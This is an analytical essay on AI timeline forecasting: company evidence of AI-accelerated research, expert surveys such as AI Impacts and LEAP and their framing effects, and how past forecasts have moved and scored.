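In October 2026, three weeks before METR's report, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model and found no significant acceleration of its research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises the evidence. DeepMind questioned 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people still had to correct or contribute to about 88% of changes. Staff handed 11.9% of changes over entirely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April.

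DeepMind combines 92 tests into an index like Anthropic's. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. DeepMind says the difference is not statistically significant and attributes Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

The ratio of those two slopes is 1.3, the low end of METR's plausible range for Anthropic. "Not significant" here means that about half a year of data could not distinguish an acceleration of 1.3 from none. DeepMind's data are consistent with a constant pace, but they look more like a modest acceleration that started later than Anthropic's.

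DeepMind's leaders have struck a more excited tone than its report. The same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called this a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The practice may have changed in six weeks. AI could also contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up overall progress much, if each advance has become harder to find. Neither man gave figures, so the report is the better evidence, although Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds some spin in it, such as comparisons chosen so that Argon always wins.

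OpenAI's own data, published later in November, showed only a small increase in the company's rate of progress. So one of the three leading companies has clear signs of acceleration, and the other two have weak signs.

How much this matters depends on the milestone. Only one company has to build a superhuman AI researcher for that milestone to be reached, so a forecaster should care more about the fastest company than the average. But the highest of three noisy estimates is likely to be too high, partly because luck helped make it the highest. The DeepMind and OpenAI results are therefore a reason to guess that Anthropic's true figure is somewhat below 1.9. They are also a reason to doubt that access to very capable AI agents is enough to double a company's pace, since all three companies have such agents.

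METR's estimate is weaker evidence about when AGI as LEAP defines it will arrive, because it concerns tasks with clear instructions, which much office work lacks. Doubling the pace of research would also bring AGI in this sense forward, but how far depends on how well the gains carry over to that kind of work.

### Who gains from disclosure

Anthropic had two reasons to welcome a dramatic finding from METR, which it had invited in. While METR was at work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors. Evidence of rapid progress also supported the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had urged the industry in September to slow down.

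Anthropic's earlier behaviour suggests the opposite. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. That version estimated a speedup of just under 2 times and called this more likely too high than too low, but also said that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

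Anthropic thus claimed less in public than in private. That is the opposite of hype, and it makes sense for a company that would face extra safety obligations and more attention from regulators once it admitted to crossing a threshold.

METR has fewer reasons to exaggerate, since it takes no payment for its assessments, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. But it depends on the companies for access. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that the companies choose their own reviewers. Reviewers who want to be invited back have some reason to avoid contradicting the companies, but METR did not agree with Anthropic's public figure in August.

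On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares. Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether a company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based its judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

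Investors can sue over a materially false statement in such a filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them, which makes the filing more credible than an interview or a launch video. But the threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from hiding risks far more than from overstating them, so these filings contain long lists of possible problems. Statements about expectations are also hard to prove false. And because METR's findings were already public, leaving the subject out would have been riskier than including it.

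Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would make this statement if a superhuman AI researcher is coming by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance if one isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 30% forecast to 39%. The ratio should be closer to 1 for someone who has already taken METR's report into account, because the report made the statement likely in either case.

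## What surveys of AI experts say, and how wording changes the answer

Surveys of AI experts collect forecasts on the view that many informed guesses are better than a few, though most of these experts have never seen a leading company's internal records. Two of the best-known surveys are AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP. In both, the forecast dates depend heavily on how the organisers phrase the question and whom they ask.

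### How AI Impacts runs its survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, choosing them by what they had published. In 2023 it tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. It wrote to around 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part, which AI Impacts counts as a 15% response rate.

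Katja Grace, who leads the project, describes the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team paid respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to opt in or out based on how worried they were about AI. The team also tested the questions on volunteers, who explained aloud how they understood each one.

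AI Impacts puts most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people), and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people). AI Impacts also varies the form of its questions at random. The people who get each version should be much alike, so if their answers are very different, the cause is almost certainly the question.

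The average of the respondents' probability curves gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116.

The 10% dates get less attention than the medians, but they matter for the comparison with company evidence. In 2023, published researchers as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher, a far less demanding milestone. A very confident minority can produce an average like this, so it doesn't mean that the typical respondent gave 10%. But the respondents as a group did not rule out a very early date.

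### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor by 2098.

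These answers are now two years old. When respondents gave them, OpenAI's o1 model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, and the best models have since reached about 40 hours. At that time, no AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Alpöge and Claude had not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. Respondents gave the 2042 date almost two years before METR's assessment of Anthropic existed, so it can't be cited as the research community's reply to that assessment.

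The publication delay also led others to cite older numbers. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 as the median from the most recent large survey, although AI Impacts had collected the newer answers 16 months earlier.

### Tasks against occupations

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. HLMI should therefore arrive no earlier than full automation of labor, but respondents in 2023 put HLMI 69 years earlier. The gap exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well, and was 56 years in 2024.

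Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to several differences between the questions:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption.
- Before dating full automation of labor, respondents have to date the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job likely to be among the last to go.
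- Some respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may read full automation as requiring adoption.

The assumption about disruption seems too weak to explain the gap by itself, since respondents would have to expect wars or other disasters to delay AI by most of a century. The exercise of naming a last job is a more promising explanation. The answer to a question about "every" occupation depends entirely on the hardest one, which people may overlook until asked to name it. If so, the later dates are better considered. But dwelling on one very hard job could also lead respondents to give dates that are too late, and AI Impacts has no test that separates the two possibilities.

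Respondents' answers about which job will be automated last also conflict with the AI Futures Project's forecast. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many AI researchers expect work like their own to be among the last automated, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be automated early and to speed up everything that follows. Researchers know their own work best, which counts in their favour, but people also tend to see more of the difficulty in their own job than in other people's.

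The wording changed the early dates and the medians by similar proportions. Measured from 2023, the forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 4 years and full automation of labor a 10% chance within 14, 3.5 times as long. The 50% dates were 24 and 93 years away, a ratio of 3.9. The occupation wording therefore made the whole forecast later, so the 69-year gap between the medians does not come only from a few respondents with extremely late dates.

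The survey contains a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That is three years later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task, including mathematics. The comparison is not exact, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them has solved. Even so, people with a worked-out view of the next few decades would probably not give both answers.

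If most researchers had such a view, replacing "tasks" with "occupations" would change the median by a few years at most. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents form an opinion while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. Respondents also seem unaware of how much they disagree. AI Impacts asked some of them how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% answered "a lot", although individual forecasts varied widely.

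The same survey can be quoted to present AGI as near (2047) or distant (2116). AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends quoting a range instead of a median. It suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That range is too wide to help planners much, but it describes the surveyed researchers' answers more fairly than a median does.

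### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also asks about dates in two ways. Half the respondents see fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that the milestone will arrive within each. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years can say so in either format, so the two halves should agree.

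In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who were asked for years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Earlier rounds showed the same effect. AI Impacts does not know which form of the question is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

| Survey round | Milestone | What respondents supplied | 50% date |
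|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | HLMI | Years | 2040 |
| 2023 | HLMI | Probabilities | 2057 |
| 2023 | HLMI | Both forms combined | 2047 |
| 2023 | Full automation of labor | Both forms combined | 2116 |
| 2024 | HLMI | Both forms combined | 2042 |
| 2024 | Full automation of labor | Both forms combined | 2098 |

One plausible cause is that people are reluctant to state a high probability for something so drastic, such as a 50% chance within 20 years. That reluctance has less effect when the question supplies the 50% and asks only for a year. The choice of periods may matter too, because respondents who see 50 years as an option may infer that it is a reasonable length of time to consider.

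Framing effects distort comparisons between survey rounds less than they distort the forecasts in any one round. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so a bias that made every round's forecast 10 years too late would not affect the change between rounds. The direction in which expert forecasts are moving is therefore better established than the date experts currently give.

### Grace's defence of the survey

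Critics of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) usually start with the people who didn't answer. One reader commented that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI's risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would probably have answered differently.

Grace replies in the FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys with larger mailing lists tended to have lower rates, and the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers, which recruited people similarly, had a response rate of 4%.

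She also has evidence that people did not leave because they disliked the questions. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the last page, and on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most often was about when machines could replace AI researchers. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else, so an unusually high response rate among worried people can't explain that result.

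This is a good defence of the survey's findings on risk, the part that critics usually attack, but a weaker defence of its dates. The invitation was vague, but it did reveal that the survey was about the future of AI. Researchers excited by recent progress may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on that subject than those who find it silly, which would make the dates too early.

One measured bias has the opposite effect. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If half the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up only 42% of respondents. Restoring the missing 8 percentage points would move the combined date earlier by 0.08 × 11, or about 0.9 years. That is much less than the 17-year difference between the results from the two forms of the HLMI question.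 Correcting for every demographic difference AI Impacts has measured would still not show which wording to trust.

Grace herself writes that there "seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that people should treat the dates as rough estimates. She thinks they are worth collecting because governments already bet on guesses about the future whenever they decide how to regulate a technology, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be in charge. She would often rather people responded to the survey with urgent, more careful analysis than acted on its exact numbers.

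### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys in which panelists give numerical forecasts about AI and write down their reasons. They also get regular practice at forecasting, which most of AI Impacts' respondents lack.

LEAP counts a wider range of people as experts than AI Impacts' survey does. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The economists and policy researchers, who made up 57% of the experts, may know more than computer scientists about how technologies spread through an economy, but fewer of them will have trained a model. LEAP also surveys superforecasters,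 who have top records on short-range forecasting questions, and members of the public.

The panel's AGI date of 2050 comes from Wave 8, in April and May 2026. It assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Including the 20% chance that this won't happen moves the experts' median to the late 2050s. A more exact figure requires finding the year by which the overall probability reaches 50%. Since the overall probability is 0.8 times the conditional one, the conditional probability in that year must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. This lies halfway between the panel's 50% year, 2050, and its 75% year, 2065. A straight line between them gives

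2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) = 2057.5,

so the unconditional median is around 2057. If the superforecasters' forecast has the same shape, theirs is around 2054.

The result is sensitive to the 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The unconditional median would be 2053 if that chance were 90%, and 2063 if it were 70%. The calculation also combines the median answers to separate questions, which may come from different panelists. It is precise enough to show that 2050 is several years too early as a summary of the panel's view, but not to distinguish 2057 from 2060.

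The framing effect that AI Impacts found may also affect LEAP's results. LEAP asked panelists when they expect AGI, and in AI Impacts' survey, people asked for years gave much earlier dates than people asked for probabilities. If the effect were as large in LEAP, asking for probabilities would double the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 and move the conditional median to 2074. Practised forecasters are probably less affected by wording, but LEAP would need to ask its panel both forms of the question to find out how much less.

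Other answers from Wave 8 help explain why the panel's date is so late. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. That is 20 years before the panel's median date for AGI, so the panelists do not regard reliable work on day-long programming tasks as a sign that AGI is close. They seem to expect slow progress on the rest of office work, or on the cost of running the system. A forecaster who disagrees with the LEAP panel about AGI may still agree with it about programming.

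The panel also expects life to change before 2050. When LEAP asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank among past technologies, experts gave an average 35% chance that it would match or exceed agriculture's. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with medians, since a few very high answers can raise an average. But the difference also suggests that some panelists expect AI to transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

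LEAP has since published two more waves. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10. Neither is about AGI timelines, so the Wave 8 dates appear to be the panel's latest.

### Forecasting a vote

LEAP has no outside judge to decide whether AGI exists, so it asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say. An earlier question of this type described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

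In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed why the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. One panelist might be sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first thinks it impossible that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second gives this a 23% chance. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote its report and posts to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

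Another critic objected that even the slow scenario included a great deal of progress, so panelists who expected less had no option that fitted their view. Seeing only ambitious scenarios may also have led them to expect more. The institute had asked for the "best matching" scenario, so a panelist could choose "slow" without believing all of it, but the critic did not think this removed the pressure to give a higher forecast.

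The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability of a definite event, namely that more than half the panel will agree. But that event is still a vote, and people may disagree about AGI for years after a system meets the definition. A panelist who expects such a system in 2040 and agreement in 2045 should answer 2045. If Yudkowsky is right that even dramatic results don't produce agreement about AI, this delay could be long. It is another reason LEAP's date should be later than a forecast of when the technology will first exist.

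### Whether current methods are enough

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

AAAI asked about a method, not a date, though sceptics often cite the 76% as evidence against short timelines. Someone can think that current methods will fail and also that researchers will soon find better ones, so all 76% could be right even if AGI arrived in 2027. It is also unclear what counts as "current". Reasoning models, which companies train by rewarding successful attempts at long problems, had only just appeared when AAAI published its results, and companies have changed their training a great deal since. Whether those changes amount to scaling an old approach or inventing a new one is partly subjective.

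Researchers who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough do not always think it is far away. Playtech.ro reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers in Cybernews' October 2026 poll said AGI would need such a breakthrough. But 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Those three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of the sample must have said both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI is here or at most five years away. The poll is small, and its loose definition of AGI makes early dates easier to give, so it is weak evidence of when a system will meet LEAP's definition.

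AAAI's result is more useful for judging extrapolations. If the respondents are right, a forecaster can't just extend a trend such as METR's time horizon until it reaches AGI, because the methods behind the trend will stop working before then. The forecaster would also have to add time for a discovery whose date nobody can predict, which should widen the range of plausible years more than it moves the median.

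### Who gets asked

Because AI Impacts finds its respondents through academic publications, its survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. LEAP recruits people by other means, but its 57 industry members made up only 21% of its experts in Wave 2, and they may not all have worked at leading AI companies.

Adding more company researchers would change the results only modestly. Suppose they make up 5% of AI Impacts' sample and on average give HLMI a 95% chance of arriving by 2042. If the whole sample averages 50%, everyone else must average about 48%. Increasing the company group to 20% of the sample would then raise the overall average from 50% to 57%. Company researchers could change the forecast substantially only if their answers counted for more than other people's, on the grounds that they have seen more.

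It would also be hard to get a fair sample of lab staff. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with 12 current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Staff with nothing alarming to report had less reason to take part. Participants may also share their employer's enthusiasm or have an interest in its success. One interviewee from Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

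Leaders in AI safety give much earlier dates than either large survey. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of having arrived. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 2033. LEAP's experts, whose conditional median was 2050, answered only two to three months later, so new evidence can explain little of the 17-year gap. Most of it must come from who the respondents were and what they took AGI to mean.

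People who think AGI is near have a strong reason to work on its dangers, while those who think it is a century away usually choose another career. A group of AI safety leaders would therefore give early dates even if the evidence were poor, so their median is not independent support for the AI Futures Project's forecast. Their opinions may still be better informed, since they have spent years on a question that many other researchers have hardly considered. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Surveying the whole field reduces the bias towards people who already expect AGI soon, but most answers then come from people who have thought about it much less.

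## How forecasts have moved, and how they have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2050, but readers can check how forecasters have revised their dates and how well they did on shorter-term questions that have already resolved.

### Earlier, later, then earlier again

The biggest recent shift in AI researchers' forecasts came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, a change that 80,000 Hours attributes to surprise at ChatGPT and similar models. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two conferences to six venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions, so most of the shift was probably a real change of mind. In the 2024 round, the date moved only another five years earlier, to 2042.

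In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was about 50 years away. By early 2025 it had fallen to 2031, and by February 2026 it had risen to 2033. Anyone can join Metaculus, so some of this movement may come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds.

LEAP avoids that problem by asking the same people again, but it repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 rather than one about the date of AGI. Panelists rated AI on a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with those they gave nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level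 of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much more since it published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, 2026) lists the medians of Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo up to January 2026, and later updates extend the list. In the table, AGI means TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

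| Forecast made | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Automated coder: Kokotajlo | Automated coder: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

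Lifland moved his forecast later in July 2025 because the group had corrected its model and METR had found that AI slowed programmers down. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) attributed the subsequent move to earlier dates mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings his date forward by 4 × log₂(3), or about six months, which is roughly a third of his total shift.

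After METR's November report, Kokotajlo's main scenario was again 2027, the year he had given for AGI from late 2022 until January 2025.

Other forecasters followed a similar path. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) charts the forecasts of people who have published at least two dated AGI forecasts. Most moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 the Metaculus community, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the chart who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart mixes definitions of AGI and rounds the forecasts to four dates, so it shows the direction of the changes more reliably than their size.

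A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't predict the direction of their next revision. Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five moving earlier would have been 1 in 32. That suggests he was reacting too slowly. In 2021 he deliberately discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines.

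### A test for changing one's mind too much

Frequent revisions can be a sign of the opposite mistake. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a person's stated probabilities, not the evidence behind them. It compares two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in probability,

uncertainty = p × (1 − p).

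A forecast is most uncertain at a probability of 50% and has no uncertainty at 0% or 100%. If forecasters follow Bayes' rule, the expected movement in their forecasts equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, so those who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

The proof takes one step. If a forecast moves from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

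(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster already knows p, and the expected value of q is p, as in Yudkowsky's conservation rule. The right side therefore averages zero.

Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 30% to 50%, then to 25%, then to 60%. The movement is

0.20² + 0.25² + 0.35² = 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.1225 = 0.225.

Uncertainty rose by 0.03, from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The forecaster has changed their mind a great deal and is slightly less sure than at the beginning. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% should expect total movement of 0.21 by the time the answer is known. This forecaster has already moved more than that, and should expect to move another 0.24.

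The path suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, because the rule holds only on average. A rational person can produce a path like this when the evidence happens to point one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Someone estimating the chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0% and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the movement totals 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, equal to the starting uncertainty, but a rational observer has a 50% chance of moving much more than that.

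A single forecast path proves nothing unless its movement is extreme. Expected movement from a 30% start is 0.21, so movement can exceed 4.2 at most 5% of the time, or the average would be above 0.21. Stricter arguments lower that 4.2 threshold considerably, but not to anywhere near 0.225.

The test is more useful on many forecasts at once. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 14 paths like the example. Fourteen people reacting to the same AI releases would not be enough, because their errors would be correlated. Augenblick and Rabin had enough data for world politics, where more than 3,000 people had forecast nearly 300 events. Those forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others.

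*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters are similar, they probably overreact to each launch video or benchmark score and underreact to the rare result that is strong evidence for an early or late AGI date.

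The movement test requires probabilities for a fixed event, so it doesn't work on the dates in the AI Futures Project's table. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no amount of movement in a person's expected values shows irrationality unless one also knows how uncertain the person was. Median years have the same weakness. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, from which Lifland infers a median of about 2070. By early 2020 Kokotajlo's figure was 40%, which implies a median of about 2050. The median moved by 20 years, but the movement statistic for that ten-point rise in probability is only 0.01.

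### Surveys and tournaments against events

The oldest evidence on accuracy is discouraging. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. LEAP's date of 2050 was 24 years away when panelists gave it, which fits that pattern. But the forecast time until HLMI in AI Impacts' surveys fell from 38 years in 2022 to 18 in 2024, so those respondents were doing more than repeating a standard interval.

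AI researchers once did well on shorter-term questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the forecasts that 352 experts made for 12 milestones in the 2016 survey. They predicted six too early and six too late. The only outcome outside their 90% intervals was that AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

Later survey rounds predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2022, respondents expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and in 2023 they moved the date to 2025. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could arguably do it by 2023 and certainly could by 2024. The surveys had shown no bias over the earlier period, but became biased because AI progress sped up.

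Superforecasters did worse on AI than their reputation suggests. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts over four months in 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, some of the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute have also turned out to be wrong.

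People who followed AI closely were much more accurate about 2025. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and social media, and Epoch AI helped analyse their answers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain they forecast.

| Benchmark | Subject | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
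|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some respondents knew of higher starting scores. Even so, these are good forecasts for a year of rapid change.

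The same people were less accurate outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. These three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three questions are too few to show that the group lacked skill on this subject, but the results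 provide no evidence that it had any.

LEAP's panelists were less accurate about FrontierMath. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI passed that score a year early and had reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group forecast 2025 almost exactly, while most of the LEAP panel, who answered later and about a later date, guessed too low. The two groups differed in how closely they followed AI, which seems to have mattered more, at least for near-term benchmarks, than seniority or a record of forecasting world events.

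Models came close to LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon even sooner. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The superforecasters expected models to reach an eight-hour 80% horizon in 2028, and the experts expected it in 2030. Models have probably reached it already. The best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of eight to ten hours if the ratio between the two is roughly the same as it was for Mythos Preview.

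Not every forecast was too low. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median respondent in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. LEAP's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026.

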